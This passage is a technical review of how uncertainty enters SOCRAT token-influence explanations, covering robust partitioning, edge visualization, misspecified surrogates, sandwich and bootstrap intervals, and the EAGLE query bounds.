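so that the omitted influences are as weak as possible in total. Without the limits on group size, putting every token in one group would cut nothing and cost nothing.

To take account of the half-widths, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a method that they credit to a 2012 paper by Fan, Zheng and Pardalos. Fan and Pardalos (2010), in *Robust Optimization of Graph Partitioning and Critical Node Detection in Analyzing Networks*, had set out the same formulation for networks whose link strengths change over time. It is a form of *robust optimization*, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. For a cut, the worst case is that the omitted edges are stronger than their means. All of them are unlikely to be at the top of their intervals at once, so the method has a budget, Γ (gamma), for the number of edges that may take their highest value. The cost becomes

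Σ θᵢⱼyᵢⱼ + the largest possible sum of θ̂ᵢⱼyᵢⱼ over at most Γ edges in J,

where J is the set of edges with a half-width above zero. In practice this adds the Γ largest half-widths among the cut edges. If Γ is 2.5, the third largest counts half.

Anyone reimplementing SOCRAT should take this formula from the paper's appendix, which matches Fan and Pardalos. The main text defines J as the edges with a positive mean and omits the sum of half-widths from the formula, so the uncertainty would have no effect when Γ is a whole number.

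An invented example with two input tokens and two output tokens shows what the budget does. Each group must contain one of each. The edge from input 1 to output 1, written 1–1, is 0.8 ± 0.9. The others are 1.0 ± 0.2 for 2–2, 0.9 ± 0.1 for 1–2 and 1.0 ± 0.1 for 2–1. Only two divisions are possible:

| Pairs kept together | Edges cut | Cost from means alone | Cost with Γ = 1 | Cost with Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
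| 1–2 and 2–1 | 1–1 and 2–2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1–1 and 2–2 | 1–2 and 2–1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Based on the means alone, the best edge to cut is 1–1, the weakest. With a budget of Γ = 1, cutting it could remove an extra 0.9 of influence, which changes the choice. Any Γ above 0.125 also changes it.

The method therefore keeps 1–1, whose interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7, because that edge might be strong. It discards 1–2 and 2–1, the two most precisely estimated edges. Many readers would instead assume that an edge in the final explanation has good evidence behind it. The robust division protects against omitting a strong influence, which is a reasonable aim for someone searching for hidden biases. Someone more worried about reporting links that do not exist could minimize the sum of the lower ends of the intervals. That sum is 0.7 for cutting 1–1 and 2–2, and 1.7 for cutting the other pair,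 so this rule would discard 1–1.

Tokens that the perturbations seldom remove, such as "they" in the sentence about the students, cause a further difficulty because all their edges can have wide intervals. Suppose the edges from "they" all have equally wide intervals, and these are the widest in the graph. Every division into two or more groups cuts at least one of these edges, because each group contains some of the output tokens. With Γ = 1, every division then gets the same penalty, and the result is the same as if uncertainty were ignored. With a large Γ, the penalty grows with the number of these edges cut, which favours placing "they" in the group with the most output tokens, whether or not it influences them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report the Γ behind their figures, so readers cannot tell how much the uncertainty changed the groups.

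Negative influences are another complication, because a logistic weight can be negative but Fan and Pardalos assume that no interval extends below zero. The constraints in SOCRAT's appendix force yᵢⱼ to be 1 when the two tokens are in different groups. They do not force it to be 0 when the tokens are together, because the minimization already does that when weights are positive. When a weight is negative, the minimization sets yᵢⱼ to 1 in both cases. Leaving aside the uncertainty term, a negative edge then lowers the objective by the same amount for every division, so it has no effect on the grouping, and a word that strongly suppresses *Unterricht* could end up in any group.

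### Solving the robust problem

The cost contains a maximum (the worst case) inside a minimum (the best division), which standard solvers cannot handle directly. Fan and Pardalos remove the maximum in two steps. They first fix a division and rewrite its worst case as a choice of shares. Each edge in J gets a share zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, the shares add up to at most Γ, and the aim is to make Σ θ̂ᵢⱼyᵢⱼzᵢⱼ as large as possible. This is a linear program, and every linear program with a finite solution has a *dual*, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to minimize

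Γp₀ + Σ pᵢⱼ, subject to p₀ + pᵢⱼ ≥ θ̂ᵢⱼyᵢⱼ and with no p below zero.

We can think of p₀ as a threshold, and of pᵢⱼ as the amount by which a cut edge's half-width exceeds it. With Γ = 1 and the division that cuts 1–1 and 2–2, a threshold of 0.2 leaves an excess of 0.7 for 1–1 and none for 2–2. The total is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, the same penalty as before.

Since the dual is a minimization, we can combine it with the search for the best division and minimize Σ θᵢⱼyᵢⱼ + Γp₀ + Σ pᵢⱼ over all valid divisions and all allowed values of p. Some of the unknowns must be 0 or 1 and others can be any non-negative number, which makes this a *mixed integer program*. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola solved it with the commercial solver Gurobi. Finding the exact optimum can take too long for large graphs, so they let Gurobi stop once its solution was provably within 10⁻⁴ of the best cost, instead of the default 10⁻¹².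 This cut the running time by orders of magnitude and barely changed the solutions. They also set a limit of two minutes, which no run reached.

Fan and Pardalos describe another way to solve it. The best threshold is always either zero or one of the half-widths. For each candidate threshold, their method adds to each edge's mean any amount by which its half-width exceeds the threshold, solves an ordinary partitioning problem, and adds Γ times the threshold to the result. The candidate with the lowest total gives the solution. A graph with 90 uncertain edges would require solving at most 91 ordinary problems. In their experiments, this was much faster than giving the mixed integer program to a standard solver.

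### Ranking the groups

When there are many groups, SOCRAT can show only the most important ones. It scores a group by adding up the means of the edges that connect it to other groups and changing the sign:

importance = −Σ θᵢⱼ, over the cut edges of that group.

A group with few strong links to the rest of the graph gets a high score because it is treated as a self-contained explanation. The score doesn't depend on the half-widths, so two groups can have the same score even if one has precise edges and the other has hardly been tested.

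The score also ignores the edges inside the group. If all weights are positive or zero, a group of tokens with no influence to or from any token gets a score of zero, the highest possible, so a pair of unconnected function words could rank first. Dividing the strength of the edges inside a group by the strength of its cut edges would avoid this, though the investigator would still need the posterior to know how certain the ranking was.

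Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola contradict their own definition when they describe the translations of the sentence about the students. They write that the most relevant group is the one with the "highest cut value", whereas their formula gives the highest importance to the lowest cut value. The wording may be a slip, but readers can't tell whether the group they single out, which contains the subject of the sentence, ranked first or last in importance.

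### Drawing the uncertainty

A simple improvement on SOCRAT's drawings is to keep line width for the mean and use opacity for the probability that the weight is positive. If the posterior is Gaussian, this probability depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. If the half-width of the interval is 1.96 standard deviations, the probability is 96% for the 0.8 ± 0.9 edge, although its 95% interval includes zero, and above 99.9% for the other three edges. Few people would notice the difference between 96% and full opacity, so the investigator would have to stretch the scale, for example by making everything below 90% very faint.

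This kind of opacity shows how certain the direction of an influence is, but shows little about the influence's size. For example, the weight of the name that a translator copied in all 50 perturbations had a 95% interval from 2.6 to 6.4. Its edge would be completely opaque because the weight is almost certainly positive, even though the size of the weight is highly uncertain. Negative influences need their own colour, with opacity showing the probability that the weight is negative. Otherwise, an edge whose weight is almost certainly negative would be invisible.

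For BayesLIME, the linear method, Slack and colleagues draw each feature's estimated importance as a line, red if negative and green if positive, inside a shaded band that marks the credible interval. The plot shows an effect's size and uncertainty on the same scale. It suits a classifier with one output and a handful of features, but a SOCRAT explanation would need a separate panel for each output token.

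Slack and colleagues treat a ranking as unclear whenever the intervals overlap, which is a cautious rule. For example, two uncorrelated weights of 1.0 ± 0.6 and 2.0 ± 0.6 have intervals that overlap between 1.4 and 1.6, but the difference between the weights is 1.0 ± 0.85, which excludes zero. If two intervals do not overlap, the interval for the difference excludes zero whatever the correlation, at least for Gaussian posteriors. The interval for the difference is therefore a better way to compare two particular tokens.

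Hiding every edge whose interval includes zero makes a graph much easier to read, but it would remove both the 0.8 ± 0.9 edge that the robust division kept and an edge of 0.0 ± 0.1. A missing edge could then mean either that the token has almost no influence or that the perturbations provided too little evidence. Drawing edges with wide intervals as dotted grey lines would distinguish the two cases. The edges that remain may not all represent real influences. If none of 90 possible influences existed and each interval had a 5% chance of excluding zero, four or five edges would appear on average.

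Edge widths also depend on whether the graph shows changes in log-odds or in probability. Removing a token with an influence of 3 in log-odds can lower the probability of an output word from 0.88 to 0.27, as in the first example with "class". If the full sentence has log-odds of 6, removing a token with the same influence lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953. Both edges have the same width on a log-odds graph. A graph of changes in probability would give them different widths, and most readers want to know the change in probability for a particular sentence.

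Showing changes in probability instead of log-odds also makes some uncertain edges look more certain. For the copied name, the surrogate had no other tokens and no constant, so its probability without the name was one half. The log-odds interval from 2.6 to 6.4 therefore corresponds to an increase in probability of 0.43 to 0.50. We know the name's effect on the probability quite well, even though its weight is uncertain. With more tokens, this calculation needs the whole posterior, because the starting probability depends on the other weights. The investigator can draw many sets of weights from the posterior, compute the change for each set, and report the middle 95% of the results. The drawback is that the change in probability depends on which other tokens are present, whereas a log-odds weight in the surrogate does not.

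### What separate intervals hide

Giving each edge its own interval doesn't show when the uncertainties in two weights are correlated. In the earlier example, a graph that hides edges whose intervals include zero would omit both "looked" and "forward", even though the interval for the sum of their weights ran from 2.3 to 4.5. A graph that draws uncertain edges fainter would show two faint edges, but one solid edge from the whole phrase would be more accurate.

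The robust division has a related problem, because Fan and Pardalos assume that edge weights vary independently. If a division cuts both edges and Γ is 2, the method adds both half-widths, about 2.8 each, to the combined mean of 3.4 and gets 9.1. Under the posterior, the top of the interval for the sum is 4.5, since "looked" can have a very high weight only if "forward" has a low one. The method therefore overestimates the worst case by a factor of two and is too likely to keep the phrase and the output word together.

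A cost that uses the covariance matrix C of all the edges would avoid this:

Σ θᵢⱼyᵢⱼ + 1.96 √(yᵀCy),

where y is the column of all the yᵢⱼ. The square root is the standard deviation of the total weight of the cut edges, so cutting both words now costs 4.5. Statisticians call this *ellipsoidal uncertainty* because the plausible combinations of weights form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, where separate intervals form a box. *Robust Critical Node Selection by Benders Decomposition* (2013) includes ellipsoidal uncertainty in an exact method for a related problem, choosing which nodes to remove from a network. For SOCRAT, it would mean replacing a linear cost with a harder, non-linear one. C would be fairly simple, however, since SOCRAT fits the output tokens separately and only edges that end at the same output token have a covariance.

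The easiest remedy is to bracket "looked" and "forward" together and draw a single edge for the sum of their weights. The investigator can find other tokens to bracket by looking for strong negative correlations in the posterior. Another option is to draw several graphs, each from one random sample of all the weights. "Looked" would have the thick line in some graphs and "forward" in others, and a reader who compared them would see that at least one of the two nearly always matters.

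### How well people read uncertain edges

In *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges*, Guo, Huang and Laidlaw (2015) tested whether people can read both the strength and the certainty of an edge from the same line. They showed 20 students random graphs with 18 nodes and 25 edges, in which each edge had a strength and a certainty from 1 to 5. Width, hue or saturation showed the strength, and lightness, fuzziness, grain (a broken texture) or transparency showed the certainty. In one task, students had five seconds to decide whether a graph contained an edge with a given strength or certainty. In the other, they had three seconds to judge which of two graphs had the higher average. Each student completed 288 trials.

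The two properties often interfered with each other. When the steps between levels were large, students read width 21.7 percentage points more accurately when lightness showed certainty than when fuzziness did, presumably because a blurred edge has no clear width. Students judged certainty from lightness 14.6 points less accurately when hue showed strength than when width did. Guo and colleagues found no significant change in how well students read transparency across the three ways of showing strength. For a SOCRAT graph, these results support using width for the mean and either lightness or transparency for the certainty, rather than blurring the edges.

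Accuracy was about 20 points lower when students looked for a single edge than when they compared whole graphs. Searching for one edge is closer to how someone uses an explanation, for example to find out whether "class" led to *Unterricht*. Guo and colleagues did not test whether people can find an edge that is both strong and certain, which is the judgement that matters most here, and they leave it as an open question. They also expect accuracy to fall in larger and denser graphs. Their graphs had fewer than 30 edges, while the graph for a ten-word translation has 90.

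Another problem with width is that people also associate it with certainty. Sterzik, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization*, asked 18 people to draw uncertain information with lines in eight scenarios, without using colour. The participants used dashing 113 times, width 77 times and lightness 45 times. Without a legend, a reader might take a thick SOCRAT edge to mean a well-established influence instead of a strong one. In later experiments, people could distinguish considerably more levels of width than of dashing or lightness. That is a good reason to reserve width for the mean, where fine differences matter more, and to show certainty in a few coarse steps. Participants used blur only twice, but Sterzik and colleagues point out that it is hard to draw, so people may still find it intuitive.

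Blur is also risky on interval bars. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) found that more blur makes an interval look wider. To add a second sign of confidence, it instead put a grey, blurred border of constant size around each interval and varied only the border's darkness. An investigator could use such a border to mark intervals that depend heavily on the prior, such as those for perfectly predictive tokens, without appearing to change their width.

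For longer sentences, a grid may work better than lines, which cross and hide one another. Acosta-Hernández, Lex and He (2026), in *Evaluating Encodings for Bivariate Edges in Adjacency Matrices*, compared four ways to show a mean and a spread in each cell of a grid. Their 156 participants each used one design to answer questions about air fares between American cities. One design used hue for the mean and lightness for the spread. Another put two small bars in each cell. The other two coloured the cell by its mean and showed the spread by the size or angle of a mark on top. Across eight tasks, the bars and the marks of varying size worked best overall, and the hue-and-lightness design was consistently worse than the others.

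SOCRAT's heatmaps already colour each cell by its mean, so adding a small square that grows with the half-width would be a small change. In the air-fare study, however, the spread came from real differences between prices. In a SOCRAT heatmap, a large square would mean that the colour beneath it might be wrong, and the study did not test whether people would trust that colour less.

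## What theory says about the intervals when the logistic model is wrong

A posterior for token influences assumes that, for some choice of weights, the surrogate gives the right probability for every combination of surviving tokens. Real models rarely satisfy this exactly. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) measured the gap between surrogates and classifiers on five tabular datasets. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's linear surrogate had a root-mean-square error of 0.499 in predicted probability in LIME's default neighbourhood. Better sampling reduced the error to 0.273 for a linear surrogate, and adding bends and interactions reduced it to 0.202. In a much narrower neighbourhood, the three errors were 0.064, 0.007 and 0.008.

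A logistic surrogate with an intercept is wrong only if a token's effect on the log-odds depends on which other tokens are present. This is common in language, where "not" can reverse the effect of the word after it. Adding nonlinear terms for individual tokens cannot improve the surrogate, because each token is either present or absent.

### The best-fit weights

Let π(x) be the actual probability that the output word appears when the surviving tokens are those in row x. The *best-fit weights* θ* are those the surrogate would reach with unlimited perturbations. They minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another:

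average over x of [π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)) + (1 − π(x)) log((1 − π(x))/(1 − p(x)))],

where p(x) = σ(xᵀθ) and the average is over the rows that the chosen perturbation method produces. The best-fit weights therefore depend on the perturbation method as well as on the black-box model.

The slope of this expression is zero at the best-fit weights. If the surrogate has a constant term, this means that the surrogate's average probability equals the true frequency of the output word, both over all perturbations and over those that keep any given token. The fit does not guarantee this match over perturbations that keep two particular tokens and lack a third.

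Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior concentrates on the best-fit weights θ* even when the model is wrong. With many independent observations, the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the prior gives some probability to weights near θ*, its effect eventually vanishes, including the effect of SOCRAT's positive prior mean. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove a similar result for variational approximations.

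The theorem requires the best-fit weights to be unique and finite. This condition fails under separation and when tokens such as "looked" and "forward" always disappear together.

More perturbations therefore concentrate the posterior around θ*, but they do not bring θ* closer to how the black-box model behaves. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) notes that the best-fit value, θ*, may not be the quantity an investigator wants.

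The posterior can also have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of estimating an average with a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1. A 95% credible interval then contains the true average only 67% of the time if the true standard deviation is 2, and more than 99.9% of the time if it is 0.5. More data changes neither figure. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the advertised level. We can follow *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) and call 95% intervals well calibrated if, with enough data, they contain the best-fit value 95% of the time. Intervals that meet this standard can still describe the black-box model badly.

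BayesLIME uses linear regression. Slack and colleagues state that, as the number of perturbations grows, its estimates converge to the "true feature importance scores" and their uncertainty goes to zero. Their proof assumes that the classifier's scores equal a linear function of the tokens plus errors that average zero, so the "true" scores are that function's weights. For a classifier that isn't linear, the same argument works with the best-fit linear weights in place of the "true" scores. Slack and colleagues also state that the uncertainty of the error term converges to the surrogate's squared bias, which does not shrink with more perturbations. BayesLIME therefore gives some warning of a bad fit, which SOCRAT does not.

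### Two tokens that cancel out

Suppose a language model reads "It is not untrue" and replies "true" or "false". It replies "false" when exactly one of the two negations, "not" and "un", is present, and "true" otherwise. The rule for "false" is an *exclusive or*. Adding or removing either token always flips the reply, so both matter.

An investigator removes each of the two negations, "not" and "un", independently with probability one half and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The reply is "false" in half of all perturbations, in half of those that keep "not", and in half of those that keep "un". A surrogate whose constant and two weights are all zero matches these three frequencies, so the best-fit weight for each token is zero.

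With 10,000 perturbations and a nearly flat prior, the surrogate's probability is close to one half everywhere, so each weight has a variance of about 16/10,000 and a 95% interval of about 0 ± 0.08. A million perturbations would narrow the interval to 0 ± 0.008. Someone who saw only these intervals would be very confident that neither negation affects the reply.

The interval is correct for the quantity it estimates. When "un" is absent, adding "not" changes the reply from "true" to "false", and when "un" is present, it does the opposite. These effects cancel when averaged over the perturbations. SOCRAT would explain the word "true", because that is the reply to the original sentence, but its weights would also be zero. Its missing constant makes no difference here because "true" appears exactly half the time.

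The missing constant does affect the weights from the linear equations that Slack and colleagues print. With 0 and 1 as the scores for "false", each negation gets a best-fit weight of 1/3 without a constant. The surrogate predicts 2/3 for the original sentence, whose actual score is 0. With a constant, both weights would be zero. In either case, the large error term would show that the fit was poor.

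Changing the perturbation method can reverse the sign of the weights, even though the language model stays the same. If each negation survives with probability 0.9, the best-fit logistic weights for "false" are −6.46. If each survives with probability 0.1, they are +6.46. At 0.9, 99% of perturbations keep at least one negation, and the surrogate describes these well. It gives "false" a probability of 0.01 for the original sentence and 0.89 when one negation is missing. It fails only when both are missing, where it predicts "false" almost with certainty but the language model replies "true". Staying close to the original sentence therefore gives a more useful explanation here, although the weights are then a poor guide to what happens when both negations are missing.

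### Adding an interaction

The investigator can repair the surrogate by adding a weight for the product of the two tokens, which is 1 only when both are present:

log-odds of "false" = a + b·not + c·un + d·(not × un).

If the language model always follows the rule, separation makes these weights infinite unless there is a prior. If it instead follows the rule 95% of the time, its log-odds are +2.94 when exactly one negation is present and −2.94 otherwise, so a = −2.94, b = c = 5.89 and d = −11.78. With each negation present half the time, 10,000 perturbations would be enough to estimate b to within ±0.25 and d to within ±0.36.

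The effect of "not" is now 5.89 without "un" and 5.89 − 11.78 = −5.89 with it, so a single edge from "not" to "false" can no longer show the influence. The graph must either include an edge from the pair or state which other tokens are present. If the investigator centres the ones and zeros, as Gelman and colleagues recommend, the separate weights become zero and the interaction stays at −11.78.

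Interactions add many parameters. Nine tokens have 36 pairs, so adding every pair to the surrogate raises the number of weights for each output token from 10 to 46. With twenty tokens the total is 211, more than twice the 100 perturbations that SOCRAT used for each translated sentence. Including every possible interaction among nine tokens would require 512 weights. Interactions are also harder to estimate. When outcomes are near one half and each token is kept half the time, an interaction weight has twice the standard deviation of a token's weight in the additive surrogate, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many perturbations.

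An easier first step is to look for interactions in the existing data. For each pair of important tokens, the investigator can split the data into four groups by which of the two tokens are present, then compare the surrogate's average probability with the observed frequency in each group. For the two negations, the additive surrogate predicts about one half in every group, while the observed frequencies are near 0 or 1. This check would miss a rule that involves three tokens but no pairs.

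### Where the randomness comes from

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) lists four sources of uncertainty in a surrogate's weights: the limited number of perturbations, the randomness in choosing them, the surrogate's approximation error, and noise in the black-box model's predictions. A credible interval from SOCRAT's regression can account for all of these except the approximation error.

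Whether the model's answers contain noise depends on *decoding*, the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. With fixed decoding, such as always taking the most probable next token, the same sentence normally gets the same output, so only the choice of perturbations is random. Perturbations with identical rows can still produce different outputs if their wording differs. With sampled decoding, the model draws each token at random, so even the same sentence can produce different outputs.

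If the investigator draws each perturbation independently and queries it once, the source of the variation hardly affects the formula for the interval, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability π has variance π(1 − π) whether the variation comes from the wording or from the decoding. The source matters once the investigator repeats queries. If 100 perturbations are each sent ten times to a system with fixed decoding, the 900 repeats add no information. Treating all 1,000 outcomes as independent makes the intervals too narrow by a factor of about √10, or 3.2.

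With sampled decoding, repeated answers to the same perturbation add some new information. If the correlation between two such answers is ρ, then m answers to each of N perturbations give roughly as much information as mN/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. For ten answers to each of 100 perturbations and ρ = 0.5, that is about 180 independent answers. Using the same 1,000 queries on new perturbations is usually more informative.

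With fixed decoding, an investigator can sometimes remove the randomness entirely. If perturbations only delete tokens, a nine-token sentence has 512 possible perturbations. Querying all of them and fitting the surrogate without a prior would give the exact best-fit weights for the case where each token is deleted with probability one half. The Laplace approximation would still give intervals of at least ±0.35, because its formula treats the 512 outcomes as a random sample from a much larger set.

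### Fitting probabilities or log-odds

Some models return the probability of each possible token as well as the text. This is usually the probability of a token at one position given the text before it, which differs slightly from the probability that *Unterricht* appears anywhere in the translation. But it removes the noise from sampled decoding and can provide much more information per query. For the copied name, a single query would show whether the probability was 0.99 or 0.9999.

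The investigator could replace the 0 or 1 in the logistic log-likelihood with each reported probability. The best-fit weights do not change, since they depend only on π(x). The Laplace interval does not become narrower, because its formula still includes coin-toss randomness for every observation. If the surrogate matched the reported probabilities exactly, the weights would have no sampling error and the interval would be far too wide.

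A poor fit limits how much the exact probabilities can help. If the language model follows the rule for the two negations 95% of the time, replacing its replies with their probabilities reduces the correct half-width at 10,000 perturbations only from 0.078 to 0.071. The remaining variation arises because the surrogate does not represent the interaction.

BayesLIME fits a linear regression to the probabilities. Fitting one to their log-odds instead gives weights in the same units as SOCRAT's. If the log-odds are a sum of token effects, ten suitable queries determine a constant and nine weights exactly. Otherwise, the linear and logistic regressions usually have different best-fit weights. For the 95% rule, when each negation is kept nine times in ten, linear regression on the log-odds gives weights of −4.7, and logistic regression on the replies gives −4.4.

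The gap can be much larger when some probabilities are extreme. Linear regression treats a change from 0.9999 to 0.999999 as an increase of 4.6 in log-odds, although that change would almost never affect the text. A reported probability of exactly 0 has log-odds of negative infinity, so the investigator has to replace it with a small number. Using 0.0001 gives log-odds of −9.2, and using 0.000001 gives −13.8. That choice can affect the weights more than sampling error.

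### The sandwich covariance

The Laplace covariance H⁻¹ assumes that outcome k has variance pₖ(1 − pₖ). Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) is the standard reference for a covariance that does not depend on this assumption. For logistic regression, it is

H⁻¹(XᵀRX)H⁻¹,

where R is a diagonal matrix with the squared surprise (rₖ − pₖ)² for each perturbation. Statisticians call it the *sandwich covariance* because H⁻¹ appears on both sides. If the surrogate is correct and there are many perturbations, XᵀRX is close to H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹. Bochkina describes the sandwich as the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator of the best-fit value can have when the true model is unknown. (The formula in Kleijn and van der Vaart's introduction is the inverse of the correct matrix, which appears later in their paper.)

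For a yes-or-no outcome, the average squared surprise differs from p(1 − p) by

(π − p)(1 − 2p).

The difference is zero when p is one half, however wrong the surrogate is, so the interval of 0 ± 0.08 for the two negations already has the right width for its target. The difference is large and positive when p is far from one half on the wrong side, and negative when p is on the right side but too close to one half.

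Both errors occur when each negation is kept with probability 0.9 and the language model always follows the rule. With 10,000 perturbations, the Laplace interval for each weight is −6.46 ± 0.29, while the sandwich interval is ±0.43. In large samples, the Laplace interval would contain the best-fit weight only about 81% of the time. Nearly all the corrected variance comes from the 1% of perturbations that lack both negations, where the surrogate assigns almost all its probability to the wrong reply.

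The Laplace variance of the average of the two weights is about a third of the correct value, while the Laplace variance of their difference is eight times too large. Some Bayesian methods correct the posterior by multiplying the log-likelihood by a single number, called a learning rate. This can't fix both errors, because it either widens all the intervals or narrows them all. The sandwich covariance corrects the variance of each combination of weights separately.

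Ulrich Müller's *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (2013) gives a Bayesian reason to use the correction. He shows that, in large samples, decisions about the best-fit value have lower expected loss if one replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance. An investigator could apply this to SOCRAT without querying the black-box model again.

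*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the HC3 sandwich covariance for linear surrogates that summarize a model over a whole dataset. HC3 divides each residual by one minus that observation's leverage, a measure of how strongly the observation pulls the fit towards itself. Without this adjustment, the intervals tend to be too narrow in small samples, because the surrogate is fitted to the same observations used to measure its errors.

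### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates the interval's width by simulation. From 100 recorded perturbations, the investigator draws 100 rows with replacement, refits the surrogate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval for each weight is the middle 95% of its estimates. In large samples, this approximates the sandwich interval. If the data contain several answers to each perturbation, the investigator should resample whole perturbations with all their answers, so that repeated answers don't count as independent evidence.

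Neither the sandwich nor the bootstrap works under separation. For the name that the translator copied in all 50 perturbations, the Laplace approximation gave a weight of 3.91 with a standard deviation of 0.91. The model's predictions nearly match all 50 outcomes, so the sandwich standard deviation is only 0.11. Every bootstrap resample contains the same 50 successes and gives the same weight, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. A few exceptions do not fully solve the problem. If two of 100 rows contradict an otherwise perfect rule, about 13% of the bootstrap resamples will contain neither and will still be separated. An investigator should therefore check the counts for each token before replacing the posterior covariance.

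Neither correction changes the best-fit weights. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can be important to a model and still have a best-fit linear weight of zero. Their example is a model that depends on the square of a symmetric feature, so high and low values have the same effect and the slope is zero. In one of their experiments, on power plant data, the intervals contained the best-fit coefficients 99.2% of the time, even though the surrogate reproduced only 6.7% of the variation in the model's predictions.

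Kim and colleagues also prove that a good fit does not guarantee stable weights. If a model's output is exactly the sum of two features with correlation c, a linear surrogate can fit it perfectly. But if an error raises one feature's measured association with the output and lowers the other's by the same amount, each weight changes by 1/(1 − c) times that amount, or 100 times when c is 0.99. For tokens such as "looked" and "forward", investigators therefore need to report both how well the surrogate fits and how uncertain its weights are.

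### Many tokens and few perturbations

The results of Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that the number of weights stays fixed while the number of observations grows. SOCRAT's 100 perturbations provide about eleven outcomes per weight for a nine-token sentence, but only two for a fifty-token sentence. Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès studied problems with few observations per weight in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2019). They let the number of weights grow in proportion to the number of observations. They found that, even when the logistic model is correct, estimates without a prior are systematically too far from zero and vary more than the usual formula predicts.

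Separation, where some combination of weights predicts every outcome perfectly, also becomes likely. Thomas Cover published a counting argument in 1965 that gives its probability when the outcomes are coin tosses unrelated to the tokens. For 100 observations, the probability is about 2% with 40 weights, exactly 50% with 50, and about 98% with 60. The argument does not apply exactly to rows of ones and zeros, because some rows can be identical, but it shows how easily a model with a weight for each token in a long sentence can fit noise.

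If the surrogate is correct and the true weights come from the prior, 95% intervals from the exact posterior contain those weights 95% of the time on average, no matter how few perturbations there are. With many tokens, the intervals' coverage therefore depends heavily on whether the prior is realistic.

When there are more tokens than perturbations, the data cannot determine all the weights. With 200 tokens and 100 perturbations, at least 100 independent combinations of the weights have no effect on the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If every weight has a prior variance of 4, the average posterior variance in the Laplace approximation is at least 2, whatever the outcomes, and a typical 95% interval is about ±2.8 or wider. The investigator can reduce the number of weights by grouping tokens into phrases or sentences, or use a prior under which most weights are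 close to zero.

### EAGLE's bounds

Chugh and colleagues try to make better use of a limited number of queries. Their method, EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), uses the same Bayesian linear regression as BayesLIME but selects each perturbation for the information it should provide. From a pool of candidates, it chooses the perturbation z with the highest value of

w(z)·zᵀVz,

where w(z) is larger for perturbations closer to the original and V is the current posterior covariance, apart from the overall error variance. The term zᵀVz is large when the perturbation depends on a combination of weights that is still uncertain. If "looked" and "forward" had always disappeared together, EAGLE would favour a candidate that kept only one of them, provided the pool contained one.

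The paper proves a limit on how much information the queries can add. For d weights and t queries, the values of w(z)·zᵀVz, each computed just before its query, add up to at most

2d log(1 + t/d).

With nine weights, the limit is 45 after 100 queries and 85 after 1,000, so later queries add much less than early ones. The proof doesn't use EAGLE's selection rule, and the same limit applies to random perturbations. The limit therefore explains why returns diminish but is not a reason to prefer EAGLE.

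A second result concerns accuracy. It assumes that the black-box model's scores follow a true linear equation with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and that each row z has a length of at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated and true weights is then at most ν once

t ≥ (1/κ)·[(β + ‖φ*‖)²/ν² − 1], where β = σ√(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)).

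Here ‖φ*‖ is the length of the vector of true weights, and κ is the rate at which the data add information about the least-tested combination of weights. If two tokens are always removed together, κ is zero and the result guarantees nothing.

Suppose there are nine tokens, each present half the time, σ is 0.2, the true weights have a combined length of 0.5, and all perturbations have the same proximity weight. We have to divide the rows by 3 to meet the length condition, which multiplies the weights and the permitted error by 3. The formula then requires about 10,000 perturbations to bring the combined error of all nine weights below 0.05 with 95% probability. Ordinary regression would typically reach that error after about 500. The bound is a cautious guarantee, so it is a poor guide to how many queries to run.

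Chugh and colleagues conclude that the required number of queries grows linearly with the number of features, d, but they treat κ as a constant. Each row has length at most 1, so κ cannot exceed 1/d. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as d², which makes a large difference for long inputs.

The accuracy result also depends on the linear equation being true. For the two negations, which negations are present completely determines the gap between the score and a linear surrogate, so the gap is not independent noise. We could treat the best-fit weights as the target instead of the true weights, but they depend on which perturbations the regression contains, and EAGLE changes those. Selecting informative perturbations could therefore change the target as well as narrow the interval. Chugh and colleagues test whether explanations repeat and how quickly the posterior shrinks, but not whether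 its intervals contain the right values.

The bounds would need a new proof to apply to SOCRAT. In EAGLE's linear regression, V depends only on the perturbations, so the method chooses perturbations without using the answers it has received. In logistic regression, the information from a perturbation is proportional to p(1 − p), and the estimate of p depends on earlier answers. The same rule would then choose new perturbations partly based on the noise in those answers, which EAGLE's proof does not cover.

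## Experiments in which the true influences are known

Researchers can check an influence estimate only on a black-box model whose workings they already know. They have used a dictionary, planted a pattern in a translation model's training data, and written functions with chosen slopes. In most of these experiments, they knew which inputs mattered but not how much. Such experiments can test a graph's edges or groups, but not its credible intervals.

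### A pronunciation dictionary as the black box

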